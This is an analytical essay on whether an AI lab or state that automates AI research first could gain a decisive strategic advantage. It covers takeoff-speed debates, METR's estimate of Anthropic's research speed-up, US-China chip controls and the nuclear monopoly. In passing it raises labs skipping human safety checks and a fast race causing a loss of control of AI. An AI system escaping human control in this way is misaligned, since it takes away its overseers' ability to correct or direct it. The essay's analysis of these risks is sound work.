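In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asked whether the leading AI project could gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let it dominate all rivals militarily and politically as well as commercially. His answer depends on how long AI takes to get from roughly human ability to far beyond it. If this takes days, the leader will finish before a rival that is a month behind has begun. If it takes decades, several projects will probably go through it at the same time. Bostrom thought that either outcome was possible if it takes months or a few years.

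In Bostrom's account, the speed of progress equals the research effort divided by the difficulty of further improvement. At first people supply the effort. After what he calls the crossover, the AI supplies most of it, so each improvement adds to the effort available for the next. Even then, progress slows if difficulty grows faster than effort. Suppose one generation of AI takes 12 months to develop and doubles the speed of research. If the next generation needs the same amount of work, it takes 6 months. If it needs three times as much, it takes 18 months.

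Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argued in *Takeoff speeds* (2018) that progress would probably be continuous. Before anyone builds an AI that is excellent at research, someone will probably build one that is slightly worse, because it is easier to build and still worth a lot of money. That system will have sped up research somewhat, and so will the one before it. Rivals would have similar systems, so no lab would go from ordinary to unbeatable in one step. Christiano's "slow" takeoff is still fast by ordinary standards, since he expected the world economy to double in four years before it first doubled in one year.

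One objection to Christiano comes from human evolution. Humans and chimpanzees have similar brains, but only humans built a technological civilization, so a small improvement in intelligence can apparently have enormous effects. Christiano replied that evolution wasn't selecting for the ability to develop technology, so that ability could appear suddenly as a side effect. AI developers aim at useful abilities from the start and are less likely to overlook an easy improvement.

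By 2020, the research group AI Impacts had searched the history of technology for sudden jumps and found ten inventions that each advanced some measure of performance by more than a century of progress at the earlier rate. It also found dozens of smaller or less certain jumps. The ten include the first transatlantic telegraph cable, the first nuclear weapons and the *Great Eastern*, an 1858 steamship far larger than any before it. The group chose many of its cases because someone had suggested them as jumps, so its list probably makes jumps look more common than they are. A jump also doesn't guarantee a reward, as the *Great Eastern* lost money as a passenger ship.

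In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019), Daniel Kokotajlo, who later founded the AI Futures Project, accepted for the sake of argument that progress would be gradual, but argued that one country or project could still gain a decisive advantage. He thought a lead should be measured by how much progress it contains. At many times in modern history, a country with technology 30 years ahead of everyone else's could probably have dominated the world. Great powers rarely have leads that long over each other, but if AI makes progress ten times as fast, a three-year lead would contain as much progress as a 30-year lead did before.

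### How a three-month lead grows

Suppose a lab is three months ahead when it automates its research, and its research then runs *s* times as fast as before. The follower needs three more months to reach the same point. In that time the leader makes progress that would have taken 3*s* months at the old pace, which is 6 months if *s* is 2 and 30 months if *s* is 10.

If the follower then gets the same constant speed-up, the gap stops growing. At a speed-up of 10, the follower covers the 30 months of progress in three months, but the leader makes another 30 months of progress in that time. The follower is still three months behind on the calendar, as it was at the beginning, but its model is now much further behind the leader's.

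If a follower repeats the leader's path three months later, the gap between them at any moment equals the progress the leader made in the last three months. Progress can therefore be as smooth as Christiano expected and still produce the large gaps that concerned Kokotajlo.

The gap keeps growing if progress keeps speeding up. In the table, the leader takes 12 months to make as much progress as a year at the old pace would bring, then 6 months to make the same amount again, then 3, and so on. The follower keeps to the same schedule, three months behind.

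| Months since the leader began | Leader's progress | Follower's progress | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1 year | 9 months | 3 months |
| 18 | 2 years | 18 months | 6 months |
| 21 | 3 years | 24 months | 12 months |
| 22.5 | 4 years | 30 months | 18 months |
| 23.25 | 5 years | 33 months | 27 months |

The halving can't continue forever, since the leader would make infinite progress by month 24. The follower's prospects depend heavily on what happens when it stops. Suppose research runs ten times as fast until it has produced 30 months' worth of progress, and then returns to the old pace because the easy improvements have run out. The leader passes through this stage in three months and the follower in the next three. During those next three months, the leader makes only three months' worth of progress at the old pace, so the follower ends up three months behind, as it was at the start.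 The lead would then be decisive only if the leader could use its large but brief advantage to do something permanent.

Copying shrinks the gap from the beginning. If published methods, distillation and hired researchers let the follower make its last three months of progress in one month, the leader gains only two months of progress in that month at a speed-up of 2, or ten at a speed-up of 10. A follower can also rent the leader's released model and use it in its own research. The leader could prevent this by not releasing its best model, but it would lose the revenue that pays for its chips.

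A follower with more chips might even overtake the leader, because automated researchers and most of their experiments run on computers. If the leader's research runs at 10 times the old pace and the follower's at 12 times, the follower gains two months of old-pace progress on the leader every month and closes a 30-month gap in 15 months. Google, with its own chips and data centers, could be such a follower.

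In autumn 2026, a follower 30 months behind the leader would have models like those of spring 2024, and few businesses would pay much for one of those to write software. The follower could lose most of the market for difficult work while keeping some income from translation and other simple tasks. That would bring the commercial race close to winner takes all. To gain a decisive strategic advantage, the leader would also have to overcome governments and rivals that can withhold chips, electricity or permission to operate.

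### How long leads have lasted

Leads at the frontier have been short so far. Epoch AI counted 17 changes at the top of its capability index between February 2024 and June 2026, and the median stay at the top was about seven weeks. If automated research doubled the pace of progress, a seven-week lead would equal 14 weeks of progress at the old pace, and with a tenfold speed-up it would equal 70 weeks, or about 16 months.

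The time a model spends at the top is only a rough measure of its lead, because that time ends when someone releases a better model, and another lab may have matched the leader earlier. Very small differences in test scores can also change the ranking without giving anyone a useful advantage. But frequent changes of leader show that being first with one model has not prevented rivals from being first with the next.

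Public rankings leave out internal models. Anthropic finished training three such models in July, August–September and September–October 2026, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that all three were better than any model the public had seen. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors.) By early November the first was at least three months old, so Anthropic's researchers may have had its help for longer than the median leader stays on top of Epoch AI's index.

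This hidden lead was over Anthropic's own products and may not have been a lead over other companies, which also keep unreleased models. Nobody outside the labs can compare the best internal models at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, so any of the three may be further ahead or behind than its public models suggest.

### Has research at Anthropic sped up?

The most detailed evidence on the feedback loop comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Anthropic gave it access to internal data and staff from August 12 to October 29, 2026. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's main estimate that by October Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR considered the estimate very uncertain and would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. A three-month lead would equal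 about 4 months of progress at the earlier pace if the figure were 1.3, and 9 months if it were 3.

The estimate draws on Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capability index. Scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. An earlier figure of 1.7, from Anthropic's documentation for its Haiku 5.5 model, was calculated without the newest unreleased models.

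METR gave two reasons why these figures might be too high. The index consists of tasks whose results are easy to check, and AI may be improving less at work that is harder to judge. Progress between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look fast by comparison.

Earlier in 2026, Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* offered other explanations for a jump in Anthropic's scores. The company had been behind on the index and might simply have caught up. It might also have used an unusually large amount of compute for one training run, which would bring future progress forward without speeding up later progress. METR later said it was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration.

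A lab that catches up with its rivals has improved faster than they have, but it hasn't gained a lead over them. METR's estimate compares Anthropic with its own past, so it doesn't show whether the gap between Anthropic and its competitors has grown.

### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR attributes about 80 percent of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI, although it is very unsure of this figure too. If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80 percent of the increase, research without AI would run at about 1.2 times the old pace, so AI makes research about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be.

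AI's contribution looks much larger by other measures. Infobae's *Claude ya escribe el 90% del código de Anthropic* (2026) reports, citing the company's prospectus, that Claude wrote more than 90 percent of the code contributed at Anthropic in September 2026. Anthropic also rated how much of its AI research and development Claude "leads" under human supervision.

| What Anthropic or METR measured | Result | Main weakness |
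|---|---|---|
| Code contributed per engineer per day, July to September 2026 | More than 45 times the 2024 average | Counts volume, whatever the code is worth |
| Employees' productivity with the best internal model | About 12 times as high as without AI | Employees' own guesses, partly from informal polls |
| Research and development that Claude "leads" | Under 1% in February 2026, 26% in August | Anthropic's own models did the rating |
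| Growth of benchmark scores since October 2025 | 1.9 times the earlier rate | Covers only work that is easy to check |

The pace of progress can rise much less than the amount of code, because coding is only part of research. Suppose a project takes ten weeks, five for writing code and five for running experiments on a limited number of chips. Even if AI reduces the coding time to almost nothing, the project still takes about five weeks, which is only twice as fast. To go ten times as fast, the lab would also have to cut the experiments to one week.

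Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as between 2021 and 2024. From this figure, Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, concluded that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's effective output under every standard economic model he considered. This assumes that AI-written code is as good and as concise as older code, and some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with his conclusion. Doubling researchers' productivity also may not double a company's progress, because the researchers have to share the same chips.

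METR called the employees' estimates very weak evidence. People answered the polls with little thought, and a person who finishes a task 12 times as fast may then have to wait for a colleague or an experiment. The estimates did move in the expected direction. A few months earlier, employees using Claude Mythos 5 had reported about half as large a gain.

### Whether the speed-up will compound

If research speed doubled only once, a three-month lead would become worth six months of progress at the old pace, then stop growing. For the lead to become decisive, each generation of AI would have to speed up research more than the last. The published evidence covers only about a year of faster progress, which is too short to distinguish steady acceleration from a one-time jump.

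METR found no major shortage of ideas, computing power or data that would stop further progress in the next 12 months, but it was not confident, because its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times as it received more information. The AI still worked mainly as an assistant. METR understood that the AI could not yet make major contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, but Anthropic's researchers saw "signs of life," according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

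Cotra (2026), who works at METR but did not take part in its investigation, writes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes a comment by Benjamin Todd, who extrapolated Anthropic's data on research automation and projected that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. Both forecasts assume that recent growth continues, but the remaining research tasks may be harder to automate than the ones AI took over first. For example, judging which experiment is worth running is probably harder to automate than writing its code.

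However, forecasters who expected little acceleration have had to revise their views. Mowshowitz reports that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. METR's best estimate is well above that, although METR still considers 1.3 plausible.

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated" progress, and its position on that threshold changed quickly. According to Cotra's summary, the threshold is met if Anthropic observes or expects capabilities to improve at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said it did not believe its models had reached this threshold. METR later judged that the public version of the report understated the acceleration. On November 2 Anthropic wrote that it might "imminently" meet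 the threshold.

Eight days later, Anthropic said it had met the threshold. Zinner (2026) points out in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that the company based this decision on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what current models had done. The documentation for Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest release, is dated November 9 and concludes, with some uncertainty, that this model does not meet the threshold. Anthropic's decision is therefore partly a forecast, and does not show that its research has already run at twice the old speed for a sustained period.

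METR (2026) also found that Anthropic's earlier risk report, from February, did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. The report's staff survey was small and its questions were too coarse, and the argument did not account for the possibility that AI could substantially speed up research before fully automating it, a possibility Christiano also emphasized.

METR wrote a report of about 100 pages, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders cannot check most of the reasoning. METR takes no payment for its evaluations, but it depended on Anthropic for the data and had to accept the redactions. Its estimates deserve more weight than a developer's claims about itself and less than a result that other researchers could reproduce.

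The redactions also bear on whether a leader could keep its advantage. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, said the redacted details were commercially sensitive and might give others "a roadmap" for going faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He evidently thinks competitors could copy at least some of what speeds up Anthropic's research. If they can, secrecy will delay them, but people who change jobs will take some of the knowledge with them.

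Safety precautions could also slow the leader. Anthropic said in its prospectus that it does not expect to be able to let Claude safely design successive generations of models without meaningful human oversight. Each human check limits how fast the research can go, so even a lab that is ahead may be tempted to skip checks.

### What the labs believe about the prize

Labs' stated expectations matter because even a false belief in a large prize can make them hurry. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz summarizes the prospectus that Anthropic filed in October 2026 as saying that the core of its business plan is "closing the loop," or recursive self-improvement, and that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it does not achieve this.

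This paraphrase comes from a writer who thinks the race is extremely dangerous, and it should not be treated as Anthropic's wording. Even if it is accurate, a prospectus warns investors about everything that might go wrong, so a warning that the company could lose to rivals is weaker than a prediction that it would. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* quotes an expert on share listings who says long lists of risks are common. The company could also lose to rivals without losing everything.

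Anthropic's leaders expect automated AI research to arrive soon. Co-founder Jack Clark put the chance that an AI will fully train its own successor by the end of 2028 at more than 60 percent, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Clark's estimate is about what AI will be able to do, so it would still hold if several companies reached that point within weeks of each other.

Anthropic's position on slowing down is harder to interpret. Fortune (2026) reported in June that the company would support a pause only if several well-resourced labs in several countries stopped under the same conditions. A lab would set such a condition if it feared that it would lose everything after a short delay. But it might also do so because a pause by one lab does little to reduce the danger from the others, as in Gan's model.

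Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has written that the company often gave up revenue or substantial parts of its commercial lead for its mission. Mowshowitz quotes this claim in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* and disputes how consistently the company has acted on it. If the claim is true, Anthropic either thought it could recover the lost ground or valued its mission more than the lead. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei also accepts that a company in second place can still encourage better practices across the industry, which is hard to reconcile with the belief that the loser gets nothing.

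Investors are funding the loop too. By mid-2026, Recursive Superintelligence had raised $650 million and Inherent $50 million to pursue recursive self-improvement, and Ricursive had raised $300 million for AI tools that design AI chips, according to The Information's *Anthropic in Talks With Samsung to Manufacture Custom AI Chip*. These sums suggest that some investors see an enormous possible reward, but they don't show how likely the investors think it is. A 1 percent chance of owning a company worth $100 billion has an expected value of $1 billion, so investing can make sense even to someone who expects the company to fail.

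A modest belief in the loop can change a lab's decisions in the same way. The lab in the earlier example gains 10 by skipping a safety test in a 100/0 race but only 2 under a 60/40 split, and skipping the test carries an expected loss of 5 either way. If the lab expects a 60/40 split but sees a 25 percent chance that the loop will turn the race into a 100/0 contest, its expected gain from skipping the test rises from 2 to 4. Once it puts that chance above 37.5 percent, the expected gain exceeds 5 and it skips the test, even if the race would in fact have ended in a 60/40 split.

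## The United States and China: what a state gains by being first

A company that comes second in AI can still make money, but a state that comes second may be in danger even if it grows richer, because its rival could use better AI against it. A market divided among several companies therefore doesn't show what a state would lose by falling behind.

Suppose AI brings benefits of 60 to the leading country and 40 to the other. Two companies with these rewards would have a prize gap of 20. But a state may count each unit its rival gains as a loss of *k* to itself. It then values winning at *W* − *kL* and losing at *L* − *kW*, so its prize gap is

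(1 + *k*)(*W* − *L*).

At *k* = 1 the gap is 40, twice as large as for a company. Rivalry widens the gap, the opposite of the effect of owning shares in a competitor. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, the winner's advantage likewise depends partly on how hostile the countries are and how quickly winning brings military power.

A lead has political value too. At a summit of Pacific countries in November 2026, President Donald Trump called the United States the world leader in "superintelligence," his preferred name for AI, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'*. China's president, Xi Jinping, has offered to help developing countries with AI and proposed an open-source community for the BRICS group of emerging economies. A country that is behind can gain influence this way, by giving away technology that the leader sells.

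### The American nuclear monopoly

The United States tested the first atomic bomb on July 16, 1945, and held a monopoly for four years and six weeks, until the Soviet Union tested its own on August 29, 1949.

Soviet scientists had started work on an atomic bomb during the war, and Stalin greatly expanded the program after the bombing of Hiroshima. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the American weapons laboratory in Los Alamos, gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the plutonium bomb, and the first Soviet bomb closely followed that design. Spying saved time, but the Soviet Union still had to find uranium and build reactors. American intelligence underestimated its progress. Weeks before the first Soviet test, the CIA thought the most likely date for one was mid-1953.

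The bomb helped the United States end the war with Japan, although historians disagree about how much it mattered compared with the Soviet Union's entry into that war. It may also have discouraged a Soviet attack on Western Europe after most American soldiers went home, but nobody knows whether Stalin would otherwise have attacked.

The nuclear monopoly did not let the United States dictate terms. The Soviet Union rejected an American plan to put atomic energy under international control. Communist governments took power across Eastern Europe, and in June 1948 the Soviet Union cut off road and rail access to West Berlin. The United States sent bombers to Britain as a warning, but kept West Berlin supplied by flying in food and coal.

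Part of the reason was that the United States had only about 13 bombs in 1947 and 50 in 1948. These might not have been enough to defeat a country as large as the Soviet Union, and the Soviet army could have overrun Western Europe in response. By mid-1953 the United States had roughly a thousand. If the CIA's estimate had been right, the Soviet Union would still have had none, and the American monopoly might have been a much greater advantage.

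AI differs from the bomb in several ways:

- AI is easier to copy. The Soviet Union needed years to build a bomb from a stolen design, but someone who steals a model's parameters can run it as soon as they have enough suitable chips.
- AI has civilian customers. Their payments help the leader develop its next model, but rivals can also buy access and learn from the model's answers.
- An AI lead is harder to see. American aircraft detected radioactive traces of the Soviet test within days, whereas a lab can finish a powerful model without any outward sign.
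- AI may change faster, so a lead of months could contain years of progress.
- AI needs more steps to become military power. One bomb could destroy a city, but a better model first has to improve weapons, intelligence or production.

### The case that being first is decisive

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) sets out the case for racing before arguing against it. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches the most capable people at every kind of mental work. In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote that superintelligence would bring "a decisive economic and military advantage." The same year, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a program like the Manhattan Project to build AGI.

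The reasoning is that a country with AGI could automate most work, including research. Its economy and technology would then advance much faster than its rival's, and it could turn both into military superiority.

AI might also weaken nuclear deterrence directly. Nuclear powers avoid attacking each other because the victim could strike back. A state whose AI could locate a rival's missiles and submarines might be able to destroy them before the rival could launch. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum present this as a danger of racing, but it is also a reason a lead could be worth far more to a state than to a company.

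US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said American labs must keep their lead because it is the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). A lead could help with that defense without letting the United States dominate China.

### Would the leader really dominate?

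Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that a small lead in AI would be enough for one country to dominate another. They imagine numbered levels of AI capability, where a country at level 30 might dominate one at level 15 but not one at level 29. Reaching level 30 first is then worth little unless the leader is also far ahead.

Rivals could prevent such a large lead by stealing the leader's models. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum rate AI companies' security at level two or three out of five, where level five protects against the most capable states. Rivals could also sabotage or bomb the leader's data centers. Even a large software lead might not quickly bring military dominance, because armies need many physical weapons and robotics has advanced more slowly than software.

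Automated research could take the leader from level 15 to level 30 before anyone responded. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that such fast progress would make the leader more likely to lose control of its AI, in which case no country would dominate. This is a good reason to fear a fast race, but a leader that kept control might still dominate.

A state that falls behind can't be sure that theft or sabotage will protect it, either. A stolen model is useful only to a country with the chips to run it, and the original owner may soon have a better one. Bombing a data center could start a war, and a threatened state might hesitate to take that risk.

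Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum illustrate their argument with simple payoffs. The table shows what one country gets, assuming that a race is dangerous for both.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| The country holds back | 3 | 0 |
| It races, and being first brings dominance | 4 | 1 |
| It races, and being first may not bring dominance | 3 | 1 |

If being first brings dominance, racing is the better choice whatever the rival does. If being first may not bring dominance, racing is still better when the rival races, and the two choices are equally good when the rival holds back. Racing is therefore never the worse choice in this table, so the case for restraint also depends on Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's claim that when a country holds back, its rival becomes less likely to race.

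In one example, the rival has a 50 percent chance of racing if the country races. If being first brings dominance, holding back is worthwhile only if it cuts that chance below 17 percent. If being first might not bring dominance, cutting the chance below 33 percent is enough. These thresholds are only illustrative, because Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum chose the numbers behind them to show an order of preference. But doubt about whether being first brings dominance still makes restraint worthwhile in more cases.

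### Inventing a technology or spreading it

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that a country gains power more by spreading a new technology through its economy than by inventing it. His argument is about general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, which change most industries. In *Tomorrow's Electricity*, a review of the book, Wellisz (2024) reports Ding's view that no single country can monopolize such a technology.

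Germany had outstanding chemists in the late 19th century, but the United States spread basic chemical processes and machine tools through more of its industries and became the leading economy. In the 1980s Japan dominated consumer electronics, yet American businesses adopted computers more widely, and productivity in the United States rose sharply in the 1990s. Ding attributes these differences mainly to how many engineers a country trains and how well it connects them with industry.

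In Ding's account the rewards can still be very unequal, but they go to the country that makes the best use of a technology over decades. Inventing it a few months earlier matters little. He thinks the United States is better placed than China, because its software skills are more widespread and its businesses have adopted more digital technology.

In the review collection *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025), Daniel Drezner objects that people may recognize a general-purpose technology only in hindsight. Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen ask whether AI is different because it replaces workers and could drive its own spread. If AI can do an engineer's job, a country no longer needs a generation to train enough engineers, which removes the main cause of delay in Ding's account.

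But AI engineers would also help the country that is behind. China could put its own slightly older models to work just as quickly, and both countries would still need time to build factories and power lines. The leader would benefit most if its rival lacked the chips to run enough AI workers.

Ding's history also contains little about sudden military advantages. He said in ChinaTalk's *Tech and the Rise and Fall of Great Powers* that he focuses on economic power because countries can convert it into other kinds, including military strength. But the atomic bomb changed the military balance before nuclear technology had spread through any economy.

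### What chip controls have done

China's best released models are a few months behind the American ones in general ability and about half a year behind in computer security. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports the view of Chris McGuire, a former US national security official, that China "remains close enough to believe it can catch up." In the models of AI races, both sides have the strongest reason to hurry when the gap is small.

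The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. In January 2026 it began reviewing export applications case by case for Nvidia's H200, a powerful but older chip. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* lists the conditions, which include a 25 percent tariff on eligible chips and a cap on exports at half the number shipped to American customers for use in the United States.

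By May 11 the U.S. government had approved 879,868 chips from Nvidia and AMD, about a quarter of the more than 3.4 million the companies had asked to export, according to Báo Quảng Ninh's *Mỹ chưa cần siết thêm hạn chế xuất khẩu chip Nvidia*. Between August and October, Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed data center products, about 2 percent of its data center revenue. In November it said it had stopped shipping them and gave no reason.

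China was also limiting imports to encourage its companies to use Chinese chips. Bessent said Chinese companies had ordered few H200s and that China was probably many years behind in making its own chips. But about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland, which suggests that government policy, not just weak demand, was keeping sales low.

Chinese companies can also rent chips abroad. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimates that this remote access could provide a quarter of China's AI computing capacity by the end of 2026 (Singh, *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*). If China lost all of this access, a three-month training run using all of the country's capacity would take four months.

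On November 16 the United States introduced a rule to restrict Chinese companies' remote access to advanced US chips. Exporters now need a license to send these chips to any data center that will give Chinese companies more computing power than about 750 H100 or H200 chips provide, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad*. The president of the Chinese technology company Tencent said the rule "sets everyone back in China," The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China* reports.

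The effect of the controls on Chinese models is much harder to measure. The gap between the best open and closed models has shrunk, and Chinese developers now make many of the best open models. This suggests that the controls have not stopped China from catching up, but without them it might have caught up sooner or taken the lead. Smuggling makes the effect even harder to measure. Researchers found numerical patterns in leading Chinese open models that suggest their developers trained them on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the United States bars from export to China.

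### Proof that leads matter, or a way to make them matter

The United States gives up chip sales to slow China down, so its government evidently believes that a lead is valuable. That belief could be mistaken, and a government can hold it without believing that the winner takes all. It might restrict chips simply to make a rival's army somewhat weaker.

The controls can also make a lead more valuable, because the United States can still get more work out of its AI after China has caught up in models. Suppose China matches an American model after four months, and each chip runs one AI worker. With a million chips each, the two countries can then do the same amount of work. If the controls leave China with 200,000 chips, it can do only a fifth as much, although its model is just as good.

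China can respond by making its own chips. U.S. export controls and China's own import limits both protect Chinese chipmakers from foreign competition. If their chips become good enough and plentiful enough, the United States will lose much of its power to keep China behind.

### Talks between the two governments

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold regular talks on AI and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. The next meeting was due by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist quoted by VOA, said one likely use of the channel would be to report an AI agent breaking into computers in the other country. He said both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents.

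Bessent said in November that he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from Sputnik, a Russian state news agency. After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19, Bessent said they had agreed that neither country should launch a major military operation without human involvement. Disputes over chips remained, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

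These agreements could reduce the danger of an accidental war, but they hardly change the prize gap. A commander who approves every attack can still use better AI to win. None of the announced measures limits how fast either country develops AI. Trump told the summit that he opposed any international regulation that would control or "stifle" AI.

### Evidence that would favor each side

| | Being first is decisive | Being first is a limited advantage |
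|---|---|---|
| Models | The gap in ability keeps growing, even if Chinese labs repeat each American advance within months | Chinese labs keep catching up, and the gap in ability stays small |
| Copying | Stolen or imitated models are soon too old to compete | Copying keeps followers close to the leader's best internal models |
| Chips | China can't make or buy enough chips to use its models widely | Chinese chips become good and plentiful enough |
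| Economy | Productivity jumps in the leading country within a year or two | Productivity depends mainly on how widely businesses use AI |
| Military | Slightly older AI can't protect submarines, missiles or computer networks | Forces with slightly older AI can still defend themselves and retaliate |

The military evidence would be the most informative, but it is also what the two governments are most likely to keep secret.
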